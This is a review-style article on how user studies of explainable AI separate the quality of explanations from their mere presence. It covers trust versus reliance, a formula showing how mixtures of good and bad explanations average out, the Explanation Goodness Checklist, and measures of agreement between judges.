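# Explanation Goodness versus Explanation Presence in User Studies of AI Systems

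## What studies of AI explanations set out to measure

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Its methods range from coloured overlays on an X-ray to paragraphs of written reasoning. Researchers test some of them in user studies, in which people work with a system and then answer questions about it or make decisions with its help. In a common design, some participants get explanations, others get none, and the researchers report how much the explanations changed trust in the system. Both explanation presence and explanation goodness can cause such a change. Presence is the mere fact that a user saw something offered as an explanation, and goodness is the quality of the explanation itself, judged independently of whether the study's users liked it.

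A hypothetical example helps explain the vocabulary. A bank uses a tool that flags transfers as fraudulent. Of every 100 transfers it flags, 80 are fraudulent and 20 are legitimate. The tool prints a reason next to each flag. A bank employee, the reviewer, reads both and then blocks or releases the transfer, without knowing which flags are wrong.

### The main kinds of explanation

The reason beside the flag could take several forms.

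- Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that counted most towards the output. The fraud tool might show the amount and the age of the receiving account in red.
- Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one, such as three earlier transfers to new accounts abroad, all of them confirmed frauds.
- Counterfactuals describe a change to the input that would have changed the output: "Below €900, this transfer would have passed."
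- Written reasons put the justification into sentences: "This customer has never paid the receiving account, which is one day old."

Highlighted features are the most common kind of explanation in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate how much each feature contributed, and on a photograph the result usually appears as a heat map. All four examples above are local explanations, which concern a single output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, for instance by ranking the features that matter most across all transfers.

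Designers also combine the forms. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) used a large language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write plain-language texts to accompany heat maps, SHAP plots and other graphics. One text, for an imagined factory inspection, explained that the yellow patch on a picture of a circuit board marked the suspected defect, but that the colour did not indicate the type of defect.

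### How a randomised user study works

In a randomised study, researchers assign participants to conditions by chance, give everyone the same task, and vary only what they want to test. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, experience, attitude to computers and everything else. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would readily produce, what the researchers varied is the likely cause.

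*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study of AI-supported fact-checking. The researchers randomly assigned 208 people to three groups. Each person saw eight claims with an AI system's verdict and certainty, and could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. The third group read text that only restated the verdict and certainty. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. The researchers made the system's verdict wrong on some claims.

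The two groups with real explanations found them more helpful, rating them 3.88 and 3.80 on a five-point scale, against 3.32 for the restatement. But participants used the AI's prediction at similar rates, 58% of the time with verdict explanations, 52% with uncertainty explanations and 54% with the restatement. Differences that large would occur about one time in six if the explanations had no effect. Trust ratings did not differ by group either. The documents may be part of the reason. In the restatement group, 83% of participants opened all of them, against 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so people without an explanation could make up for it by reading. The results might have been different in a task without documents.

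Warren and colleagues used a between-subjects design, assigning each person to one explanation condition. Slightly more than 55% of the studies surveyed by Rong and colleagues did the same. About 30% used a within-subjects design, in which everyone goes through every condition, and the remaining 15% or so mixed the two. Truss and colleagues used a within-subjects design, in which 128 participants rated the same seven graphics with and without written texts, in random order. With the texts, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of five, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. A within-subjects design needs fewer people because each participant serves as their own comparison, but what they learn in the first round can carry over into the second. The study also measured understanding and trust with a single rated statement each, so the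 results reflect what people reported and leave open whether they would have acted on the predictions.

### Trust, skepticism, reliance and understanding

Trust is a user's attitude that the system can be depended on. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) draws on a 2004 definition by the automation researchers Lee and See, who tie trust to situations of uncertainty and vulnerability, in which the user has something to lose. A reviewer who wrongly releases a transfer has to face a robbed customer, but a paid participant reviewing invented transfers may risk very little, so a trust questionnaire may not measure the same attitude in the participant.

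Skepticism is a user's doubt about the system or its outputs, warranted or not. Visser and colleagues argue against treating it as the low end of a trust scale, following psychologists who regard trust and distrust as two dimensions. On this view, low trust is an absence of confidence, while high distrust is active wariness and vigilance, and a person can have high trust and high distrust at the same time. For example, a good reviewer might expect most flags to be right and still watch for the one in five that is wrong. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have rarely tested the two-dimensional view empirically. Even so, researchers who want to report on skepticism are safer asking users about it directly than inferring it from a low trust score.

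Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a tool flags 100 transfers as fraudulent and 80 of them are, a reviewer who blocks all 100 relies on the tool completely and makes 20 mistakes. A reviewer who blocks the 80 fraudulent transfers and releases the other 20 relies on the tool less, but does so appropriately.

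Suppose two reviewers fill in a questionnaire after a week with the tool. Ana rates "I trust this tool" five out of five, yet she releases many flagged transfers because customers complain to her in person when she wrongly blocks them. Ben rates it two out of five but blocks everything the tool flags, because he has one minute per transfer and no other information. The questionnaire would suggest that the tool sways Ana more, but the log of decisions shows that it sways Ben more.

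Both patterns occur in the literature. Rong and colleagues cite users who said they trusted a model and then did not follow its suggestions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, as Ben does. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found in interviews and think-aloud sessions that students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to approaching an expert. Interviews of this kind can show that trust and reliance diverge and suggest why, but they cannot measure how common this is.

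Studies also use the word "trust" for different things. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) treats self-report scales as unreliable and open to bias, so it measures "demonstrated trust" through participants' behaviour, which amounts to measuring reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends keeping the two terms separate, on the grounds that questionnaires suit attitudes such as trust, behavioural records suit actions such as reliance, and neither is a good substitute for the other. Anyone comparing two studies of "trust" therefore needs to check what the participants did in each.

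A user's understanding of a system, or mental model, is their working picture of what information it uses, when it fails and what it will do next. Here too, researchers can either ask people whether they understand or test them, for example by having them predict the system's next output. Rong and colleagues report that the two methods often give different results. In one experiment they describe, people rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it.

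### The causal chain from explanation to performance

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model of the system, which in turn enables them to trust it appropriately and perform well with it. Suppose the fraud tool shows a clear, precise and sufficiently detailed reason beside each flag, and the reviewer feels that the reason makes sense of the flag. Over many flags, she learns that the tool reacts strongly to new receiving accounts and doesn't account for house purchases. When it flags a first payment to a notary, she doubts the flag, checks the payment, and releases the money.

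Goodness is the first link in this chain, and its authors distinguish it from satisfaction. People who did not build the system judge goodness by examining the explanation before users work with the system. Satisfaction is the users' judgment after they have worked with it. The two can differ because a hurried reviewer using the system may find a careful explanation unsatisfying.

The chain leads to appropriate trust, which can mean less trust when an explanation exposes an error. If the tool flags the notary payment and gives "new receiving account" as its only reason, a reviewer who knows about the house purchase has grounds to reject the flag. Good explanations should raise doubt about the 20 mistaken flags. Many XAI studies, however, assume that explaining a system will raise trust in it, an assumption that Visser and colleagues discuss as the explainability-trust hypothesis, a term from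 earlier work. A study that counts every fall in trust as a failure would score good explanations lower for raising that doubt.

The 2018 authors proposed the chain as a hypothesis and had reservations about its later links. They wanted researchers to test whether good performance indicates a good mental model, and cited work on a simulated industrial plant in which operators could perform well with limited or even incorrect understanding. The published version of their paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), calls the chain "deficient" as psychology but keeps it as a guide to what an evaluation should measure.

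Part of the objection is that the chain treats users as passive recipients of explanations. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), describe people as actively explaining the system to themselves, using whatever they are shown and what they learn from watching it succeed and fail. On this account, a reviewer may build a sound mental model despite poor explanations, by seeing which flags turn out to be wrong. The paper still draws four questions for any evaluation from the old model: whether the explanation is good, whether it satisfies users, whether they really understand it, and whether it improves performance. It adds that XAI researchers at first assumed the explanations they gave users were good and sufficient.

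### How often researchers test explanations on people, and for what

Most XAI papers involve no users, so they can't address these questions. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase suggesting human evaluation. The team removed 16 as off topic, read the rest, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, included some kind of human study.

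That percentage is best treated as a minimum. The search looked for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" with "participants". The authors acknowledge the imprecision and point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated a method with users. The two shares differ largely because the teams chose their papers differently, but by either count, a large majority of papers did not report testing with users.

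A study with human participants is not necessarily useful. Of the 128, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable. Others compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one that had grammatical errors or logical flaws.

Rong and colleagues sorted the 97 papers they reviewed into four categories: trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of the person and the AI. Trust appears in 31 of the papers and joint performance in 20. Among the trust studies that compared explanations with no explanations or with randomly generated ones, about half found that explanations raised trust and half could not confirm it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and only two that measured reliance,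 even though the action taken is what affects the patient. Reliance has recently received more attention elsewhere. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis selected all measure appropriate reliance objectively, and most date from 2023 to 2025.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from a review by Kim and colleagues that these outcomes are not interchangeable. Kim and colleagues examined 73 papers and found 30 separate components of evaluation in use, including the quality of explanations in context. Rong and colleagues' four-part scheme has no separate category for explanation goodness. The closest entry is a group of eight papers that checked whether people could understand the explanation itself, as distinct from the model behind it.

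### Goodness and presence

Two versions of the fraud tool might differ only in the sentence beside the flag. One shows "The receiving account is one day old, and this customer has never sent more than €300." The other shows "This transfer has features associated with fraud." Reviewers receive an explanation in both versions, so explanation presence is the same. But only the first explanation gives them facts to check, since the second just repeats the flag.

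The better-looking sentence could still be bad in a way that no reviewer would notice. The tool may have flagged the transfer because of the time of day it was sent, regardless of the account's age. The reason given would then be plausible, meaning that it seems sensible to a person, but it would not be faithful, because it would not accurately report what produced the flag. Different measures of goodness detect different faults. Independent judges with a checklist would object to the empty sentence, but detecting the unfaithful one requires testing the system itself.

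Some experiments hint at how much an explanation's content matters, apart from its presence. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, one group received counterfactual explanations with single values and another received them with ranges. Only the ranges increased reliance significantly over a control group without explanations. Reliance also rose with single values, though not significantly, so the result is weak evidence that ranges were better. Still, whether a study reported that counterfactual explanations increase reliance could have depended on which form it tested.

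## Why comparing explanations with no explanations is not enough

A presence-only comparison compares users who get explanations with users who get none, without measuring or varying how good the explanations are. Its basic step, showing an element such as a reason to some people and hiding it from others, was the most common manipulation in the trust experiments that Visser and colleagues surveyed. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the US military research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues found that most of the experiments they examined had not evaluated explanation goodness beforehand, and that none had included a group given clearly deficient explanations. Some later experiments deliberately vary quality, but Rong and colleagues still found that most researchers had not thoroughly checked whether their explanations were faithful before showing them to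 participants.

### How good and bad explanations average out

Suppose that some participants in the explanation group get good explanations and the rest get bad ones. Call the share who get good ones q. The observed effect is the difference in average trust between the explanation group and the group without explanations, and it equals:

observed effect = q × (effect of good explanations) + (1 − q) × (effect of bad explanations)

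Suppose that good explanations raise trust by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale and bad ones lower it by 0.8 points. Three laboratories run the same experiment on similar people, but each uses its own software to generate the explanations.

| Laboratory | Share of good explanations (q) | Calculation | Observed effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 | +0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 | 0 |
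| C | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 | −0.48 |

If people without explanations average 4.00, the groups with explanations average 4.48 in laboratory A, 4.00 in B and 3.52 in C. A reports that explanations increase trust, B finds no effect, and C finds that they reduce it. All three measured correctly, and their participants have identical psychology. A larger sample would not help, because it would only give laboratory B a more precise estimate of zero effect.

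Nor can a researcher work backwards from the result, since the formula has three unknowns and the experiment supplies one number. A rise of 0.48 points fits all of these accounts:

- Good explanations raise trust by 0.8 points, bad ones lower it by 0.8, and 80% are good. Better explanations would raise trust further.
- Every explanation raises trust by 0.48 points, whatever its quality. Better explanations would leave trust where it is.
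- Good explanations lower trust by 0.8 points because they reveal a weak model, bad ones raise it by 0.8 because they hide the weakness, and 20% are good. Better explanations would reduce trust.

The formula is exact when each participant sees explanations of only one quality. It is an approximation in the many experiments where people see a mixture and rate their trust once at the end, because one absurd explanation may lower a participant's opinion of twenty sensible ones. Quality also comes in degrees, and q depends on how goodness is measured. A batch of explanations that are clear and specific but unfaithful might score 0.9 on a judges' checklist and zero on a test of faithfulness.

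The spread of trust scores in Laboratory B's data might indicate that some explanations were bad. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 among people who get the same treatment, combining two equally sized groups whose averages differ by 1.6 points raises it to about 1.44. An unusually wide spread in the explanation group is therefore a reason to inspect the explanations, but it doesn't prove that some were bad, because people can also react differently to the same explanation.

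Epidemiologists call this problem "multiple versions of a treatment." *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes how researchers can define a treatment as one thing when it includes several versions, each of which may affect the same person differently, making the estimated effect unstable. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives breastfeeding as an example. "Starting breastfeeding" covers mothers who stop within weeks and mothers who continue for months, exclusive and supplemented feeding, and milk from the breast or a bottle. An effect estimated for one mixture of these may not carry over to a population with a different mixture. The same problem applies to user studies of explanations, because "getting an explanation" is at least as loosely defined.

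Some explanations also go unread. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, installed a smart heating system in ten households for seven weeks. The 18 participants made only limited use of the app's interactive charts and written logs, which showed how the system had learned their preferences. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched their own view. If only 40% of laboratory A's participants read the explanations, and unread ones have no effect, its result shrinks from +0.48 to +0.19. A reader of the published study could easily mistake the smaller result for evidence of weaker explanations.

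### Four causes of a rise in skepticism

Suppose the bank from the earlier example starts showing reasons beside its fraud flags, and a questionnaire then finds that reviewers have become more skeptical of the tool. Poor explanations could be the cause. A reviewer who reads "This transfer has features associated with fraud" forty times a day may conclude that the tool's developers were careless, even if its flags are accurate.

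The explanations may instead be faithful and the model weak. If the tool flags transfers mainly by the time of day, and the reason it gives is accurate, a competent reviewer should trust it less. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations revealed that a classifier recognised photographs of wolves only by the snow in the background. Participants' trust fell, which was appropriate.

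A sound reason can also clash with what users expect. Suppose fraudsters' software omits spaces from payment references, and the tool has learned to use this. "The payment reference contains no spaces" would be a faithful report of a useful pattern, but it would sound ridiculous to a reviewer who had never heard of it. *Perceived System Predictability* describes an image-classification study in which people who saw implausible explanations underestimated the system's accuracy, compared with people who saw plausible ones.

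Finally, explanations take effort to read. A reviewer with one minute per transfer may resent four paragraphs of reasoning, even if it is accurate, and blame the tool. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants preferred concise, actionable explanations to long technical ones, and interactive explanations sometimes increased their mental workload.

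A skepticism score alone can't separate these causes. The table lists a measurement for each pair.

| Causes to separate | What to measure | How the results would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explanations or a weak model | Independent ratings of the explanations and a test of their faithfulness | Poor explanations fail at least one of these checks. Good explanations of a weak model pass both. |
| Poor explanations or a clash with expectations | What users expect the reasons to be, recorded before they see them | With a clash, doubt is greatest where a reason departs from expectations, even if independent judges rate it highly. |
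| Poor explanations or the burden of reading | Reading time and rated workload | With a burden, doubt rises with length and workload even among highly rated explanations. |
| A weak model or a clash with expectations | Accuracy of the outputs whose reasons users doubt | With a weak model, these outputs are wrong unusually often. With a clash, they are right about as often as the others. |
| A weak model or the burden of reading | Doubt about right and wrong outputs, recorded separately | With a weak model, good explanations concentrate doubt on the wrong outputs. With a burden, doubt falls on right and wrong outputs alike. |
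| A clash with expectations or the burden of reading | Prior expectations and the length of each explanation | A clash produces doubt about a surprising reason of five words. A burden produces doubt about long reasons that users fully expected. |

Several causes may affect the results of one study, so researchers need these measurements for each output, not only as session averages.

The extra skepticism helps if it falls mainly on the wrong flags. Suppose 80 of every 100 flags are right, and the explanations lead a reviewer to reject 20. If she rejects the 20 wrong ones, all her decisions are correct. If her doubts fall evenly, she rejects 16 right flags and 4 wrong ones, so only 68 of her decisions are correct, fewer than the 80 she would get right by accepting every flag. A questionnaire might record the same skepticism in both cases.

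Rong and colleagues also point out that good explanations can reveal a model's weaknesses, and that users may express their annoyance with the model by giving the explanations low ratings. A researcher who used those ratings to measure goodness would be worse off than one with no measure at all, because they would attribute the rise in skepticism to poor explanations when in fact good explanations had exposed a bad model.

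Researchers also disagree about whether a rise or a fall in a measure counts as success. In research on perceived fairness, Rong and colleagues found several teams that wanted explanations to make a system seem fairer and one that wanted them to make it seem less fair. Either goal can be right, depending on whether the model is actually fair.

### Three causes of a rise in trust

A rise in trust is just as ambiguous. Good explanations may have shown users that a sound model reasons sensibly. Persuasive but unfaithful explanations may have made the model look more sensible than it is. Or users may have taken the mere presence of explanations as a sign that the system is competent.

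Sadeghi and colleagues tested persuasive explanations of a random classifier, which did no reasoning. They told 162 participants that a machine-learning system would help them label data. Each participant made eight predictions about stroke risk, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. After each prediction, they saw the system's answer and could switch to it. The researchers selected cases so that half of the system's answers were right.

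One group saw only the answers. The other also saw explanations. An algorithm assembled these by finding similar past cases that supported the random answer. For instance, one explanation was that 86% of people with similar values also had a low risk of stroke. The figures came from real data but were not used to produce the answer.

When a participant and the system disagreed, the odds of switching to the system's answer were 2.18 times as high with explanations as without. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). The odds of giving a higher rating to "I trust the system" were 2.68 times as high with explanations. Measured by faithfulness, q was zero in this experiment, but trust still rose. So bad explanations can have a positive effect, unlike the −0.8 assumed in the laboratory example. The effect probably depends on whether users can tell that the explanations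 are bad, which these participants had little chance to do.

A test of faithfulness would distinguish good explanations from persuasive but unfaithful ones. Recording reliance separately for right and wrong outputs would show whether any added trust did harm. To separate the effect of either kind of explanation from the effect of its mere presence, a researcher needs a comparison group that gets text with no useful content. If trust rises as much in that group as in the others, users were probably responding to the presence of text. Rong and colleagues warn that an experiment with unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect.

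The same checks would help with results that look strong. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) tested a system that offered people hints based on their facial expressions. Adding explanations raised scores on a trust questionnaire by 1.29 standard deviations and led participants to accept more of the hints. But accepting more hints is an improvement only if people needed them, and neither result shows whether the content of the explanations mattered or only their presence.

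### The dispute over whether explanations increase trust

The assumption that explanations increase trust has a reasonable basis. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) lists mechanisms that earlier researchers proposed. Explanations may help people understand a system in terms of beliefs and goals, give the person and the system shared ground for working together, and let users evaluate the logic of a decision. In all of these accounts, trust follows understanding. The paper considers this incomplete because people may also need trust where explanation is difficult.

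The assumption that explanations build trust is still common. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) treats trustworthiness as the main objective of explainability and places explainability first among the things needed to achieve it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics principles, found that many assumed explanations would build trust without describing how or giving evidence. The papers also rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

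Visser and colleagues object that the assumption doesn't account for explanations that expose errors, such as the reason beside the flagged notary payment. Average trust could therefore rise or fall, depending on how often the system is wrong and how much users trusted it before.

The mixed evidence fits this objection. As the previous section noted, about half of the relevant trust studies in Rong and colleagues' survey found a rise in trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The paper also estimated that 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Its figures imply that the underlying correlation ranges from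 roughly zero in some studies to nearly 0.4 in others.

That average is hard to interpret because the 90 studies covered data governance, algorithmic transparency and interface design as well as explanations in the narrow sense. The analysis also did not separate the studies by explanation quality.

Newer experiments still disagree on whether explanations increase trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with a system for Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses past results to suggest which settings to try next. Explanations given as rules, visuals or ordinary language all raised their total score on a trust questionnaire, with rules raising the average from 56.4 to 59.9. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of agents that choose actions from programmed beliefs, desires and intentions, using scenarios about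 a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue system. Neither full explanations nor contrastive ones, which explain why the agent did one thing rather than another, changed trust significantly compared with no explanation.

The three laboratories show that unmeasured explanation goodness could produce a record like this by itself. This does not establish that it did so, and there are at least three other possible causes.

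Sadeghi and colleagues argue that users' response to explanations depends on how easily they can check the system's output. When checking is easy, users judge the system by its performance and either have little use for explanations or use them to find errors and trust the system less. When checking is hard, they rely on other signs of competence, including explanations. This accounts for many of the conflicting findings, but it may be too flexible. When studies of hard tasks find no effect, Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that users were too uncertain to engage with the explanations or that the researchers measured trust in the wrong way. Their own experiment tested only misleading explanations on hard tasks, so it can't show that easier tasks would have reduced the effect.

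The effect of an explanation also depends on the user's expertise. Visser and colleagues cite research in which novices over-relied on a system because they could not detect its errors, while experts in the subject adjusted their view of the system as they read its explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants with prior experience of AI were especially skeptical, while those without it were easily persuaded to replace a correct answer with the AI's misleading one. Two laboratories could therefore show identical explanations to different populations and get different results.

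How researchers measure trust can also affect the result. Rong and colleagues list a study of explained medical suggestions which found that trust rose when measured by behaviour but did not rise significantly when reported by participants. Both results came from the same explanations, so explanation quality can't account for the difference. At least some of the disagreement in the literature must have another source.

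The accounts also overlap. A bad explanation may raise or lower trust depending on whether the user can tell that it is bad, which depends on the task and the user's expertise. The effects of good and bad explanations in the formula would then vary between studies, along with q. Researchers would need to record explanation goodness across many studies, and check whether results agree more among studies with similar explanations, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from it.

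### What a presence-only comparison can establish

Presence-only comparisons are still useful for some questions. Suppose the bank wants to know whether switching on its tool's reasons will change how much its reviewers trust the tool. It shows the reasons to a random half of them for a month, then compares the two halves. The difference is a valid estimate of the effect of adding this feature, for these reviewers and this work. The bank doesn't need to know q, because it wants the average effect over the tool's mixture of good and bad reasons, and the same software will supply the same mixture after the launch.

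Rong and colleagues advise including a group without explanations because an experiment that only compares explanation techniques will always have a winner, even if every technique is worse than showing no explanation. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) describes this group as especially important when it is unclear whether explanations have any influence, and suggests varying the content of explanations once researchers have shown that they are generally useful in the setting.

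That order is risky, however. Laboratory B would find no average effect in the initial comparison and might never go on to vary the content, even though good and bad explanations had strong but opposite effects on its participants' trust. It is safer to include some variation in quality from the start, or at least to rate the explanations before concluding that they make no difference.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) call the comparison with no explanations flawed because they expect almost any explanation to beat none on most measures. Their objection applies most strongly to researchers who present such a result as evidence that their explanations are good. Studies can still include a group that gets no explanations. Their own experiment, which taught people chess tactics, had one alongside a group given empty explanations and a group given useful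 ones.

The bank also could not conclude that explaining AI systems increases trust in general, because another tool will have a different mixture of explanations. Nor could it predict the effect of improving its own explanations. If the formula's example values held, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the effect from zero to 0.48 points, but if reviewers respond only to the presence of text, the same improvement would change nothing. The result may also not hold outside the test, because reviewers who read every reason during a supervised trial may ignore most of them six months later, as many heating app users did.

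The bank also couldn't use a rise in trust to decide whether to keep the feature. In Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment, trust rose in a system that was no better than a coin toss. The bank would have to count the frauds its reviewers released and the legitimate transfers they blocked in the month's decisions, with and without the reasons.

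## Rating explanations with independent judges and with users

Someone has to judge explanations to estimate q, the share that are good. Hoffman and colleagues wrote two questionnaires, the Explanation Goodness Checklist for independent judges and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for users. The questionnaires have nearly the same wording, so they differ mainly in who answers them and when.

### The Explanation Goodness Checklist

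A judge answers yes or no to seven statements about an explanation:

- It helps me understand how the tool works.
- It is satisfying.
- It is sufficiently detailed.
- It is sufficiently complete.
- It is actionable, meaning that it helps me know how to use the tool.
- It lets me know how accurate or reliable the tool is.
- It lets me know how trustworthy the tool is.

The judges rate the explanations before participants see them. The judges may be researchers or experts in the subject, but in an experiment they should not be the system's developers, because developers want their explanations to pass and already know what each one is supposed to convey.

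The 2023 version, *Measures for explainable AI*, keeps all seven statements but drops a note in the 2018 appendix that reserved the list for independent evaluation of other people's explanations. Its section heading describes goodness as the system designer's perspective. The text still requires outside judges in a controlled experiment, but both versions also let developers use the list while designing. When a published study reports using the checklist, the developers may therefore have graded their own work, so readers have to check who the judges were.

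The statements need editing before use. Several refer to how the tool works, which suits a global explanation. A strict judge would answer no to these when rating the explanation "The receiving account is one day old", because one reason for one flag does not explain how a fraud tool works. For this explanation, "why the tool flagged this transfer" would be better wording.

There is also no pass mark for the seven answers. The 2023 paper argues that thresholds come from policy, not from a measure itself. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which answers make an explanation good, for example a yes on understanding, detail and completeness. Adding up the seven answers would lower the score of a short explanation that omits the tool's error rate, even if the screen shows that rate elsewhere.

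### How a false explanation can pass

None of the seven statements concerns whether the explanation is true to the system. The one about accuracy refers to the tool's accuracy, not the explanation's. Suppose the fraud tool flags a transfer for its time of day, as in the earlier example, but prints this:

"The receiving account is one day old, and this customer has never sent more than €300. Nine in ten flags of this kind turn out to be fraud. Call the customer before releasing the money."

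A careful judge could answer yes to all seven statements, because the text gives a clear reason with figures, recommends an action and reports how often such flags are right.

Hoffman and colleagues' own test materials include a similar case, a deliberately bad answer to the question of how computers predict hurricanes. In it, computers look up the paths of past hurricanes that started in the same place and pick the most frequent one. The good answer describes a mathematical model that divides the atmosphere into small regions and calculates what happens at their boundaries. The bad answer is coherent and about as long as the good one, so a judge who knows no meteorology might well approve it.

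The omission is odd because the checklist's developers knew of the criterion. Hoffman (2019) listed "veridicality or fidelity" first on a slide of goodness criteria from the literature. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page in an online toolkit for XAI researchers, also includes accuracy about the thing explained among the marks of a good explanation.

Adding an eighth statement would solve only part of the problem. Judges with access to the bank's records can check whether the receiving account is one day old, but only a test of the system can show whether the account's age produced the flag. The judges' answers to a statement about faithfulness would therefore measure plausibility instead.

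### Two judges and how far they agree

XAITK notes that data on the checklist's reliability would be useful, so a study that uses the checklist should report how consistently its own judges answered. A workable procedure for two judges has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of the explanations that participants will see, including some that accompany wrong outputs.
2. Describe the intended user and decision in a paragraph, and write down what earns a yes on each statement. The rating guide in *KEA Explain* (2025) does this for a five-point scale. For accuracy, a 1 means major errors and a 3 means mostly accurate with small errors.
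3. Train the judges together on examples that will not count.
4. Have them rate alone, in random order, without knowing which method or condition an explanation belongs to.
5. Calculate agreement before they discuss anything. Then settle the disagreements, by discussion or with a third judge, and keep the original answers.

Suppose two judges each decide whether 100 explanations are good.

| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no | Total |
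|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: yes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge A: no | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, an observed agreement of 0.80. But two people who each said yes 70% of the time at random would often agree too. Both would say yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both no with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

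kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value depends on the mix of explanations as well as on the judges. If two judges rate 100 explanations, both approving 85, both rejecting 5 and disagreeing on 10, with each judge approving 5 of those 10, observed agreement is 0.90 but kappa is only 0.44. This is because two judges who each approve 90% of explanations would agree on 82% by chance. A sample with very few bad explanations is a poor test of whether judges can recognise them.

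The judges' disagreements also affect q. In the first example, q is 0.60 if both judges must approve an explanation and 0.80 if one approval is enough. With the laboratory example's effects of +0.8 and −0.8 points, the predicted change in trust is +0.16 points under the strict rule and +0.48 under the lenient one. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could pick whichever prediction matched them better.

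Training seems to help judges agree. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), three experts discussed the criteria and some sample entries in a one-hour workshop, then answered yes-or-no questions about the same 48 explanations. Their kappa was 0.71, and they divided the remaining 312 explanations among themselves. The team also had GPT-4o, an older language model, answer the questions. It matched the experts on about 95% of answers on average, but on only 82% for one type of contrastive explanation, which it judged more harshly than they did. These percentages include some agreement that would have occurred by chance.

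Other panels agreed much less. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) gives the usual cut-offs for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that also handles larger panels and rating scales. Values above 0.8 count as highly reliable, values from 0.67 to 0.79 as moderate, and anything lower as low. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), a panel of four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated explanations of an automatic controller. On greenhouse scenarios, their alpha was 0.26 for clarity and 0.12 for accuracy. The paper describes 0.26 as moderate agreement, but it is low by the usual cut-offs, so the alpha value is a better guide than the label.

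The same experts agreed more when they compared two explanations directly. But when participants ranked explanations in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), agreement was moderate to low. The authors attribute this to the complexity of the task and to individual differences. Rankings also can't be used to determine q, since the better of two explanations may still be bad.

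Averaging ratings over more judges reduces noise. If r is the reliability of one judge's ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.2, the average of two judges has a reliability of 0.33, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.71.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) recruited 167 people online to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, with about 24 people rating each one. Individual raters agreed little with one another, and even the average ratings were only modestly reliable.

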